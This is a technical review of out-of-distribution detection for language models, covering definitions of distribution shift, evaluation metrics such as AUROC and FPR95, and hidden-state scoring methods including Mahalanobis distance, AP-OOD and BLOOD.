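# Detecting out-of-distribution text with and without access to a language model's internals

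## What counts as out-of-distribution text, and what a detector can see

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means spotting inputs unlike those a machine-learning system was built to handle. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model for summarising news articles that receives a cooking recipe. The model writes its summary as fluently as ever, so the operator cannot tell from the fluency whether the summary is any good. Much smaller differences in the input can also make a summariser fail. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summariser on BBC articles and then gave it articles from CNN. A common failure was a summary that read "All images are copyrighted".

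An OOD detector runs alongside the model and computes an OOD score for each text, which is higher the less familiar the text is. The operator picks a threshold, and the system rejects any text that scores above it, reroutes it or sends it for human review.

### Familiar compared with what

Text is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a reference set, such as the training data of a classifier or a sample of the requests a service is meant to handle. Text of the kind that set represents is in-distribution, and text that differs from it in topic, task, style, language or intent is OOD. For example, a recipe is OOD for a news summariser but in-distribution for a cooking assistant. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) frames the problem this way for specialised AI agents, with a gate that determines whether each request falls within an agent's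 scope or should go elsewhere.

The usual formal definition of OOD text comes from anomaly detection. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes normal behaviour in a task as a probability distribution and calls a data point anomalous when its probability density is at or below a cut-off. Hofmann and colleagues apply this to text. If p is the distribution behind the reference texts, a text x is OOD when p(x) < ε, for some small ε. Nobody knows p for news articles, so a detector computes a score in its place. The score need not be a probability, but it should be higher for less probable texts.

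Taken literally, the definition works poorly for text because long texts have tiny probabilities. If every token (a word or piece of a word) has probability 0.1, a 20-token sentence has probability 10⁻²⁰ and a 200-token article has probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, so a cut-off on raw probability would flag articles simply for their length. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found that a text's raw probability was highly sensitive to its length and averaged over tokens instead.

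Junk text can also have very high probability. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that a density cut-off treats the most probable points as the most normal. Arora and colleagues found that repetition easily fools language models because it raises a passage's probability so much. *Trust The Typical* (2026) shows the same problem geometrically. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues turned 10,000 harmless prompts into points in a 1,024-dimensional space and found 90% of them in a hollow shell around the average. A text exactly at the average, where a Gaussian fitted to the data peaks, would resemble almost none of them.

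Researchers also disagree about whether to treat rare inputs and inputs from another distribution alike. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a distribution of cats, where a dog comes from another distribution but a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an improbable member of the right one. They treat both as anomalies because essentially the same methods detect them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish the two because a point can fall in a low-density region without any shift in distribution. For the summariser, a BBC report on a regional cheese-rolling contest is rare but belongs to the right distribution, while a CNN report on a general election covers a common subject but comes from another one. A density cut-off may well flag the BBC report and pass the CNN one. An operator who wants to avoid such false alarms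 has to include enough unusual but legitimate articles in the reference set.

### Why pretraining data makes a poor reference set

Defining OOD text for a large language model as anything absent from its pretraining data rarely gives a usable test. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that pretraining corpora are so large that it is difficult to define what they leave out. For practical purposes, it instead defines OOD data as data that is irrelevant to the main task or far from normal inputs.

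Open training data only partly helps identify out-of-distribution text, because presence in the data is a matter of degree. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses OLMo 2, whose pretraining corpus anyone can search. It counts how often each six-token run of a text occurs in that corpus, averages the counts and takes the logarithm. The result measures how densely the corpus covers the text, and any cutoff between "present" and "absent" is the researcher's choice.

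A model can also do badly on the kinds of text it saw in pretraining. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) put single-character typos into 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. Web text is full of typos, so a test based on pretraining would presumably class those questions as familiar. To get text that was safely outside a model's training data, Suresh and colleagues had to train their own small model, with 25 million parameters, on simple machine-written stories that contained essentially no typos.

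Broad pretraining makes many domains less exotic, but the task rule, prompt style, tool interface or safety policy can still change (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The only fairly clean boundary that pretraining gives is in time. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's knowledge ends at a cut-off date and that new tasks keep appearing after it. Even then, text is usually new in its subject matter rather than in its words or grammar.

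The reference set has to be chosen to fit the intended use. It can be much smaller than a pretraining corpus. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 BBC articles to represent in-distribution text for the summariser, and Ganguly and colleagues used about 40,000 examples from three public instruction datasets to represent acceptable prompts. The boundary is still unclear. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training data are unambiguously in-distribution. By convention, researchers count the held-out test portion of the reference dataset as in-distribution and some other dataset as OOD.

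### Semantic shift and background shift

Text can differ from a reference set in what the system must do with it, or in how and where somebody wrote it. Arora and colleagues formalize this distinction for classifiers by dividing the features of a text into semantic features s and background features b. The distribution of semantic features depends on the label y that the classifier must predict, so p(s | y) ≠ p(s). Background features have the same distribution whatever the label, so p(b | y) = p(b).

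Background shift is a change in b. For example, a classifier trained to tell positive from negative IMDB film reviews might be given book reviews from GoodReads. Words like "best" and "beautifully" still indicate a positive review, but "book" has replaced "movie". Semantic shift is a change in s, and it typically introduces a class the system has never had. For example, a dialogue system for booking flights might receive a request for meal vouchers, which fits none of its labels. Lang and colleagues base their formal definition on this case. Training labels run from 1 to K, while test labels run from 1 to K+1, with the extra label covering everything unknown.

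The distinction matters in practice because different scores work better for different shifts. Arora and colleagues found in their experiments that token probabilities did better on background shift and a classifier's confidence did better on semantic shift. But real texts seldom shift in only one way. The recipe, for example, changes both topic and layout. Arora and colleagues sort each pair of datasets by whichever shift dominates. A summariser also has no labels to define s, so one has to decide what its task is before applying the distinction.

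Machine-learning surveys use related terms. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) define covariate shift as a change in the inputs but not in the relation between inputs and labels. This covers most background shift. Label shift is a change in the mix of labels, and concept shift is a change in the right label for a given input. Their example of a changing world is a model trained on data from before 2023 that is asked "Which team does Messi play for?" The model may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. A detector that reads only the question cannot catch this, because people asked the same question in the same words in 2022.

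Researchers also grade shifts by distance, as near-OOD and far-OOD. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan et al., 2023) defines near-OOD text as text from the same domain as the reference data but from different classes. For example, if the reference set holds requests to transfer money, "What is in my bank accounts?" is near-OOD. Far-OOD text comes from a different domain, such as a question about the first American in space when the reference set holds film reviews. Near-OOD text is typically harder to recognise.

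Papers define near-OOD and far-OOD differently. Ren and colleagues call text from other news publishers near-OOD and text from online forums and chat dialogues far-OOD. Their near-OOD is a background shift with the task unchanged, whereas for Liu, Zhan and colleagues it is a semantic shift with the background unchanged. Near-OOD results from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Arora and colleagues argue that some popular far-OOD tests are unrealistic, because users typically know what a system is for and rarely send it input meant for a different task. That is less true of an agent pipeline, where software passes requests along automatically.

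### What a detector can read

The target model is the model whose inputs or answers the detector checks. How much of the model the detector can access depends on who runs the model and on what terms.

| Access | Also known as | What the detector can read |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | White-box | Hidden states, attention and weights, as well as probabilities and answers |
| Probability | Grey-box | Probabilities of tokens or classes, and the answers |
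| Output-only | Black-box | The answers to whatever text the detector sends |

A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each one, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million numbers. These numbers may still lack the distinction a detector needs. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect images of dogs by measuring how far their internal features were from those of the training images. They did barely better than chance, because telling cats from vehicles does not require the features that separate cats from dogs.

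With probability access, the detector gets far less information, only the probability the model assigned to the actual token at each position or how spread out its predictions were. The probabilities of the prompt's tokens help indicate whether the prompt is unusual, while those of the answer's tokens help indicate how certain the model was when writing it. Yang and colleagues note that providers who offer a model only through an API, a programming interface over the internet, often withhold these scores. The detector can then only query the model and compare its outputs, for instance by sampling several answers to one prompt and measuring how much they agree.

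Terms for the levels of access vary. Some authors call a model black-box when they can read its token probabilities but not its hidden states. A study can also use different levels of access for different models. Suresh and colleagues read the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, but had only the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5-thinking-nano.

### Whose internals

A detector can use hidden states without any access to the target, by reading them from another model. Ganguly and colleagues pass each prompt through three openly available embedding models, which turn text into vectors, and compare the result with the vectors of safe prompts. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) handle a closed target by feeding its prompt and answer into an open model, which they call a "tool LLM", and reading the hidden states there.

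Such a detector has internal access to the tool and, at best, output-only access to the target. Its score measures how unfamiliar the text is to the tool. Suppose the tool's training data ends in 2024 and the target's in 2026. A question about a product launched in 2025 may get a high score even if the target's training data covers the product well. The opposite mistake is worse because the operator gets no warning. Text in a language that the tool handles well and the target handles badly can get a low score.

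Liu, Pan and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that the quality of an answer to a prompt does not depend on which model wrote it. That seems right for judging answers, and a stronger tool may even judge better. But the argument does not extend to identifying inputs the target can't handle, because a different network will probably have a different scope, which Guérin and colleagues define as the set of inputs on which a model is correct. This difference is not a problem for an operator who only wants to keep a banking assistant to banking. The reference set then depends on the service rather than the target model, and any model that represents banking requests well can be used for the measurement.

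### Unfamiliar, wrong or harmful

People use OOD detection to look for unfamiliar inputs, likely wrong answers, or harmful content, and the literature often fails to distinguish these. The question about Messi, sent to a model with training data from before 2023, is familiar and harmless, but the answer is likely to be wrong. A recipe sent to the news summariser is unfamiliar, yet a capable model may summarise it well. A request for a convincing email that tricks bank customers out of their passwords is harmful, but it can be in everyday business English and well within a model's abilities.

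*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated wrong answers and OOD inputs as two related problems and proposed the same score for detecting both, the classifier's highest class probability. This score tends to be lower in both cases, which may be one reason people have confused the two. But a classifier can be as accurate on OOD text as on familiar text. Arora and colleagues report that a sentiment classifier fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film reviews, was right on 93.8% of SST-2 texts and 94.4% of Yelp reviews, which cover restaurants and other businesses. A perfect OOD detector would reject every Yelp review, including the 94.4% that the classifier got right, and accept the 6.2% of film reviews that it got wrong. In other cases, accuracy does fall on OOD text. A model that judges whether one sentence follows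 from another dropped from 90.1% to 67.5% accuracy when the test sentences came from a different dataset. When a text belongs to a new class, the classifier is always wrong because it doesn't have the right label.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate monitors on whether they catch errors, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for this. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly objects that most OOD work that starts from a defined classifier says it aims mainly to catch that classifier's failures, but tests whether the method detects a change of dataset. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) finds that failure detection and OOD detection are still evaluated largely separately, and calls for a joint assessment. Where an operator can grade answers, the critics have the better case, and the operator should test the detector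 on whether it catches errors. OOD scores are useful where no graded answers exist, or where the operator wants to reject out-of-scope requests even if the model could answer them.

A classifier's uncertainty about an input is different from the input being out-of-distribution. Li and colleagues show that a classifier can be unsure about an ordinary input and confident about an out-of-distribution one. For example, a film review that reads "It was fine, I suppose" is hard to label as positive or negative, but it is in-distribution for a classifier trained on film reviews.

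Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts are OOD by definition, since they must depart from natural language to work. They therefore model only safe prompts and flag whatever deviates. Their results on toxicity and jailbreak benchmarks are strong, which suggests that much of the harmful text in those benchmarks looks unlike ordinary instructions. The definition is less convincing, because harmful text such as the password email above needs no strange wording. Their OOD category also groups off-topic queries with toxic content and attacks, so a detector built on it will treat a harmless but odd request as a threat.

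### Score, threshold, AUROC and FPR95

Suppose four in-distribution texts get OOD scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two OOD texts get 3.5 and 5. No threshold separates the two groups. A threshold just below 3.5 flags both OOD texts but also flags the in-distribution text at 4. Raising it to just above 4 avoids that error but misses the OOD text at 3.5.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks texts, without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random OOD text scores higher than a random in-distribution text. Here, four in-distribution texts and two OOD texts form 8 pairs. The OOD text at 5 scores higher than all four in-distribution texts, and the one at 3.5 scores higher than three of them, so 7 of 8 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.875. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would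 give.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank in-distribution text as more OOD than the OOD text. Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.389 from one of their hidden-state scores when they tested a translation model on legal text. The legal text was labeled OOD, but it shared more of its individual words with the training data than any other test set did.

FPR95 measures a detector at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of in-distribution texts. It is the share of OOD texts that the detector mistakenly accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. If the threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 in-distribution texts and 60 of 200 OOD texts, FPR95 is 60/200, or 30%. The 95% is a convention for comparing methods, and a busy service may be unable to tolerate rejecting one legitimate request in twenty.

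AUROC and FPR95 can disagree about which task is easier. Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B without fine-tuning, using a distance between hidden states as the score. AUROC was 0.942 on travel requests and 0.905 on banking requests, which suggests travel is easier. But FPR95, where lower is better, was 48.5% on travel and 40.8% on banking. In both cases, the detector accepted at least two in five out-of-distribution texts despite an AUROC above 0.9.

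FPR95 figures are comparable only if the papers count the same class as positive. Liu, Zhan and colleagues treat OOD text as the negative class, and Hofmann and colleagues likewise set the threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution texts, which gives FPR95 as defined above. Arora and colleagues instead set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD texts and report the share of in-distribution texts wrongly flagged. Ganguly and colleagues do the same with harmful and safe prompts, so their figure of 2.0% on OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive language, is the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged as harmful.

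In the six-text example, 95% of either class has to mean every text in it. Accepting every in-distribution text lets through one of the two OOD texts, or 50%. With the same scores, catching every OOD text flags one of the four in-distribution texts, or 25%. AUROC stays at 0.875 if a paper swaps both the positive class and the sign of the score, as it should, but falls to 0.125 if it swaps only one. The sign is worth checking too, because Arora and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues both give familiar text the higher score.

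## Scoring text from a model's hidden states

A model tends to give similar texts similar hidden states. With internal access, a detector can therefore compare a new text's hidden states with those of the reference texts and treat a large distance as a sign of unfamiliarity. The basic method has five steps:

1. Run every reference text through the model.
2. Keep the hidden states from one layer, which gives one vector per token.
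3. Pool the token vectors into a single vector per text, usually by averaging them.
4. Compute the mean of these text vectors and their covariance, which records how much they vary in each direction.
5. Put each new text through the first three steps and measure how far its vector lies from the mean.

The operator does the first four steps once. Scoring each new text then takes a little arithmetic and one pass through the model, which the model needs to make anyway to answer. The method doesn't change the model or require anyone to label data.

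### Mahalanobis distance

The usual choice for step 5 is Mahalanobis distance. For a text vector z, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, its square is

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ shrinks differences in directions where the reference texts vary a lot and magnifies them where the reference texts hardly vary.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with a mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. For the point (2, 0), d² is 2²/4 = 1, so the Mahalanobis distance is 1. For the point (0, 1), d² is 1²/0.25 = 4, so the distance is 2. The second point is nearer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but it gets the higher OOD score because the hidden states of reference texts seldom fall that far from the mean in that direction.

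A single mean can represent the reference texts poorly when they form separate clusters. If a service handles both flights and bank accounts, the mean lies between the two groups, and a text that belongs to neither may be close to it. When the reference texts have class labels, the detector can compute a mean for each class, use one covariance matrix for all classes, and score a text by its distance to the nearest mean.

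### Relative distance and nearest neighbours

Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including many that have nothing to do with the task. Ren and colleagues correct for this by fitting a second mean and covariance to a broad background set and subtracting one squared distance from the other:

relative d²(z) = d²(z, reference) − d²(z, background)

For the news summariser, the background was 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. Suppose a BBC article full of stray symbols has a squared distance of 50 from the reference set and 48 from the background, while a forum post has 30 and 10. The plain score ranks the article as more OOD. Subtracting the background distance gives relative scores of 2 for the article and 20 for the forum post, so the forum post ranks higher, as it should. If both sets followed Gaussian distributions, the relative score would be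 twice the logarithm of how many times more probable the text is under the background than under the reference set, plus a constant.

The correction usually helps. When Hofmann and colleagues reran both versions on the summariser's input, the relative one raised average AUROC from 0.884 to 0.933. On an English-to-French translation model, it raised the average from 0.710 to 0.792, but on legal text AUROC fell from 0.605 to 0.301, far worse than guessing. The background data for the translation model was ParaCrawl, another collection of web text. Legal prose is presumably even further from the web than from the model's training data, so subtracting the background distance made it look in-distribution.

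A nearest-neighbour score avoids the Gaussian assumption. The detector scales every vector to length 1, finds the reference vector that is k-th closest to the new text's vector, and uses the distance between them as the score. With k = 1, a single strange reference text can make similar strange texts look normal, so a larger k is safer. The detector must store the reference vectors and search them for each new text. For a model with 1,024 numbers per hidden state, 100,000 reference vectors take about 400 megabytes, whereas a covariance matrix takes about 4 megabytes.

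Neither score is consistently better. In tests by Hofmann and colleagues on the summariser, Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC on the hidden states of the input (0.884 against 0.804), while nearest neighbours had a slightly higher one on those of the generated summary (0.885 against 0.860).

### What averaging loses

Averaging a text's token vectors can erase the difference between in-distribution and OOD texts. Hofmann and colleagues show this with texts of two tokens each. In-distribution texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them, even though no OOD token is near an in-distribution one.

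Their method, AP-OOD, keeps the form of Mahalanobis distance but replaces the average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. It starts from the fact that squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over directions:

d²(z) = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz − wⱼᵀμ)²

In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, the directions are w₁ = (0.5, 0) and w₂ = (0, 2). The point (0, 1) has dot products 0 and 2 with them, so d² = 0² + 2² = 4, as before.

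AP-OOD then changes how it pools the tokens by giving token t a weight proportional to exp(β wᵀzₜ) for each direction w. Tokens that point along w count for more, and β controls how much more. At β = 0, every token has equal weight. If there are also as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions, and the texts are of equal length, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance on token averages.

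In the two-token case, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The in-distribution tokens have projections of 2 and −2 onto w. Their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled projection is 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a projection of 0, so their pooled projection is 0 whatever the weights. Pooling all the reference tokens the same way gives a reference value of 1.93. The squared distance is therefore about 0 for in-distribution texts and 3.7 for OOD texts.

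The directions no longer come from a covariance matrix, so AP-OOD has to learn them. It does so from N reference texts by minimising

L = (1/N) Σᵢ d²(text i) − Σⱼ log ‖wⱼ‖²

The first term pulls reference texts towards the reference values. Alone, it would allow a useless solution in which every w and every text's distance is zero. The second term prevents this because it grows without limit as any w approaches zero. The final OOD score is d² minus the same logarithms, which are constant after training and don't affect the ranking.

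In the full version, each direction becomes a "head" that can hold several vectors, and the weights cover every pair of a token and a vector in that head. Hofmann and colleagues set the number of heads and vectors so that AP-OOD had as many parameters as the covariance matrix. They trained it for 1,000 steps on the hidden states of 100,000 reference texts, without updating the language model.

### How well attention pooling works

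Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a PEGASUS summariser fine-tuned on XSUM, a set of BBC articles, and on a translation model trained on WMT15, a standard set of English-French sentence pairs. The summariser's OOD texts came from Reddit, chat dialogues, CNN and the Daily Mail, and a collection of 38 news publications. The translation model's came from eight sources, including software manuals, the Koran, film subtitles and news. The table gives averages from the February 2026 preprint, which differ slightly from the figures in the ICLR 2026 abstract.

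| Hidden states or probabilities | Score | XSUM AUROC | XSUM FPR95 | WMT15 AUROC | WMT15 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Mahalanobis | 0.884 | 39.7% | 0.710 | 80.5% |
| Input | Nearest neighbour | 0.804 | 60.6% | 0.710 | 80.3% |
| Input | Deep SVDD | 0.916 | 27.8% | 0.697 | 83.1% |
| Input | AP-OOD | 0.989 | 4.7% | 0.748 | 75.3% |
| Output | Perplexity | 0.638 | 63.2% | 0.723 | 77.1% |
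| Output | Entropy | 0.793 | 56.3% | 0.691 | 77.9% |
| Output | Mahalanobis | 0.860 | 41.5% | 0.715 | 84.3% |
| Output | Nearest neighbour | 0.885 | 39.0% | 0.744 | 81.1% |
| Output | Deep SVDD | 0.883 | 32.3% | 0.692 | 85.7% |
| Output | AP-OOD | 0.964 | 16.3% | 0.774 | 70.4% |

Deep SVDD trains a small network to map the reference vectors into a small sphere and scores new texts by their distance from the sphere's centre. Perplexity and entropy use only the model's token probabilities.

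On summarisation, AP-OOD improves greatly on Deep SVDD, mainly in the hardest case, CNN and Daily Mail articles. Deep SVDD wrongly accepted 74.2% of these articles, while AP-OOD accepted 12.9%. There was little room for improvement on Reddit posts because Deep SVDD wrongly accepted only 0.4% of them.

The translation results are much weaker. AP-OOD has the best averages, but at the usual threshold it still misses seven in ten OOD texts. The far simpler entropy score beat it on the Koran and on one of the news sets. Hofmann and colleagues explain that probabilities work better here than in summarisation because a source sentence leaves little freedom in its translation, so spread-out predictions indicate trouble. An article has many good summaries, so the predictions spread out even when nothing is wrong.

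These results are "unsupervised" only in the sense that AP-OOD never trained on outliers. Hofmann and colleagues chose its settings by testing candidates on C4 or ParaCrawl texts that stood in for OOD data. The choice of β had a large effect in a separate test on the summariser's input, where FPR95 was 4.0% at β = 0.25 but 25.4% at the smallest non-zero value they tried, hardly better than Deep SVDD. An operator with no outliers to test on would have to guess the settings, although any β from 0.25 to 2 gave an FPR95 below 20%.

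With the small general-purpose model Pythia-160M and its pretraining corpus as the reference set, AP-OOD reached an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.776 for perplexity and 0.678 for Mahalanobis distance. AP-OOD's lead over perplexity was much smaller in FPR95, at 55.8% against 59.3%. On posts from 4chan, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.353, so it tended to rank them as more familiar than the model's own training data.

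AP-OOD takes far less time than generating text. For a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens each, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds and Mahalanobis distance took 0.5 milliseconds. PEGASUS took 28 milliseconds to read the input and about 35 seconds to write the summaries. AP-OOD is less useful for explaining why a text was rejected. When Hofmann and colleagues inspected the tokens that received the most weight in OOD texts, they could rarely trace the high score to particular words.

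### Adding artificial outliers to AP-OOD

If the operator has some artificial outliers, AP-OOD can learn from them directly. The supervised version treats exp(−d²) as the probability that a text is in-distribution. For N reference texts and N′ outliers, it minimises

L = [Σ d²(reference texts) − λ Σ log(1 − exp(−d²(outliers)))] / (N + N′)

An outlier at d² = 0.1 adds 2.35 to the second sum, while one at d² = 3 adds only 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on outliers that still look familiar, and λ sets how much weight the outlier sum gets. In the unsupervised loss, the logarithm keeps the w's from all shrinking to zero. Here the outliers do that, because they would then have a distance of zero and an enormous penalty.

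AP-OOD's FPR95 on the summariser's input fell to 0.1% when it was trained with 10,000 C4 texts as outliers, compared with 1.0% for a plain classifier trained on the same two sets and 22.8% for relative Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues also varied the number of outliers. AP-OOD had the highest AUROC at every number they tested, and its results improved with more outliers.

On translation, 100,000 ParaCrawl outliers reduced average FPR95 on the input from 75.3% to 49.4%, but on medical text the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted rose from 61.6% to 79.8%. Hofmann and colleagues warn that outliers shape the boundary the detector learns, so the boundary may be in the wrong place if the real OOD texts look different. This seems to have happened with medical text.

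### Scores that read change across layers

The scores so far use a single layer. Others measure how a text's representation changes from one layer to the next.

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) do this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, with a method called BLOOD. Their hypothesis is that training teaches a model smooth transitions between layers for the kind of text it trains on, and that the transitions stay rougher for other text. A transition is smooth if a tiny nudge to the hidden state at one layer causes only a small change at the next. The Jacobian matrix J lists how much each number at the next layer changes per unit change in each number at this one, and BLOOD's score is the sum of its squared entries:

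φ(x) = Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ²

If each hidden state consists of two numbers, a layer that halves both has a score of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A layer that triples one and leaves the other unchanged has a score of 9 + 1 = 10.

Computing J in full is slow because it takes one pass per number in the hidden state. BLOOD instead estimates the sum φ(x) by drawing two random vectors v and w, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and computing (wᵀJv)². The expected value of this quantity is φ(x), and Jelenić and colleagues average it over 50 random pairs.

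BLOOD's main advantage is that it needs only the model's weights and no reference texts. This suits an operator who has downloaded a fine-tuned classifier and can't get its training data. Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on each of eight classification datasets and tested BLOOD with sentences from a general news corpus as OOD text. It often beat other methods that need no reference data, particularly with ELECTRA. But Mahalanobis distance, which needs reference data, beat it in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Mahalanobis distance is probably the better starting point for an operator who has even a modest sample of acceptable texts.

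BLOOD's performance also depends on how hard the model's original task was. With ELECTRA on a dataset of patents, its AUROC was 0.967. When Jelenić and colleagues cut the dataset to two classes, BLOOD's AUROC fell to 0.717, while the AUROC from using the classifier's highest class probability rose from 0.786 to 0.932. They suggest that training on a hard task makes the transitions rougher for unfamiliar text as well as smoother for familiar text, and that training on an easy task does not. All the methods did poorly on near-OOD text. BLOOD was the best of them on a shift from film reviews to Yelp reviews, but its AUROC was only 0.627.

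The TV Score, short for trajectory volatility, addresses a problem specific to mathematics. An algebra question and a geometry question can both have the answer 4, so the hidden states of the answers crowd together even when the questions have little in common. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) therefore looks at the route a text takes through the layers. It computes a Mahalanobis distance f at every layer, using reference texts at that layer, and averages the size of the change between neighbouring layers:

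TV = average over layers l of |f(yₗ) − f(yₗ₋₁)|

Suppose one answer has distances of 3, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 at four successive layers, and another has 3, 7, 2 and 4.5. A score based only on the last layer is 4.5 for both, but their TV Scores are 0.5 and 3.8. Because a single outlying layer can dominate the average change between layers, the paper also defines a version that smooths the trajectory first.

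TV Score is easiest to justify when answers are short and drawn from a small range, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. In ordinary prose, the final hidden states stay further apart, so a simple distance works better there than on short answers. Scores like these can also vary with a text's length or rank texts in reverse, so their direction needs checking before use.

### Choosing the layer, the pooling and the reference set

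Most methods discussed here use the last or second-to-last layer. Upper layers represent more of a text's meaning and task, while lower layers represent more of its spelling and grammar. Jelenić and colleagues found that the last transition between layers usually worked better than an average over all transitions. One exception was RoBERTa on a collection of newsgroup posts, where the average scored 0.835 and the last transition 0.720. Storing several layers from the same pass and comparing them on validation data takes few extra resources.

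For a model that reads an input and then writes an output, the operator must also choose whether to score the input's hidden states or the output's. Scoring the input states lets the operator reject an input before the model generates anything. AP-OOD also performed better with input states on summarisation, though it did better with output states on translation.

The right pooling depends partly on the type of model. In BERT and RoBERTa, every token's vector depends on the whole text, so the vector of the special token at the start can represent all of it. In a model such as Llama or Qwen, each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. The first token's vector is therefore the same whatever follows, so the detector has to use the last token's vector or an average of the token vectors.

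The averages should also cover comparable stretches of text. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fitted a detector to whole requests, then scored each new request repeatedly as its tokens accumulated. The early scores were unstable because they averaged only a few tokens, but they became more reliable towards the end of the request.

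The reference set needs more texts than a hidden state has numbers. With fewer, the reference vectors don't vary at all in some directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. That means more than 1,024 texts for PEGASUS and more than 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. Even 10,000 texts were too few for versions of AP-OOD with few heads and many vectors per head. These versions overfitted, scoring the reference texts they trained on much lower than held-out ones.

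Directions with very little variance also distort the scores. If the reference texts have a variance of 0.0001 in some direction, a deviation of 0.1 in that direction adds 100 to a new text's squared distance. Barkley and colleagues add a small constant to the variance in every direction before inverting the matrix. With a constant of 0.01, the same deviation adds about 1. If held-out reference texts score clearly higher than the texts used for fitting, the operator needs a larger constant or more texts.

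### Whether to fine-tune first

When the target is a classifier, the operator can read hidden states from the fine-tuned model or from the original pretrained one. The results of two 2023 papers on this choice largely agree, although the papers are often cited on opposite sides.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that RoBERTa detected changes of domain almost perfectly without any fine-tuning. With newsgroup posts as the reference set and sentence pairs from RTE, an inference test, as OOD text, its FPR95 was 0%, compared with 24.8% for the best fine-tuned version. With IMDB film reviews as the reference set and shorter reviews from SST-2 as OOD text, Mahalanobis distance gave an FPR95 of 0.4% before fine-tuning and 61.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

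The result reversed when the OOD texts came from the same domain as the reference set. Uppaal and colleagues divided news headlines by topic, and used some topics as the reference set and the rest as OOD. Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained model had an AUROC of 0.550, close to guessing, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.877. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.816 on the pretrained model and also improved with fine-tuning.

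Both results follow from how training arranges the vectors. The pretrained model puts each domain into one tight cluster, well away from other domains, with known and unknown topics mixed together inside it. Fine-tuning splits the cluster into one group per class. Unknown topics then tend to fall between the groups. But because so much of the space now separates classes, text from another domain may land near one of the groups.

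Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. They compared four background shifts with four semantic shifts, again with RoBERTa and Mahalanobis distance:

| Hidden states from | FPR95, background shift | FPR95, semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 29.9% | 70.7% |
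| Fine-tuned model | 81.0% | 33.9% |

They also found that as they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, its vectors became steadily worse for predicting a sentence's length or whether two neighbouring words were swapped. Detection of IMDB reviews as OOD declined at the same time. This supports their explanation, but this pair of datasets makes the task look easier than it should. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews 19, so a detector could do well by counting words.

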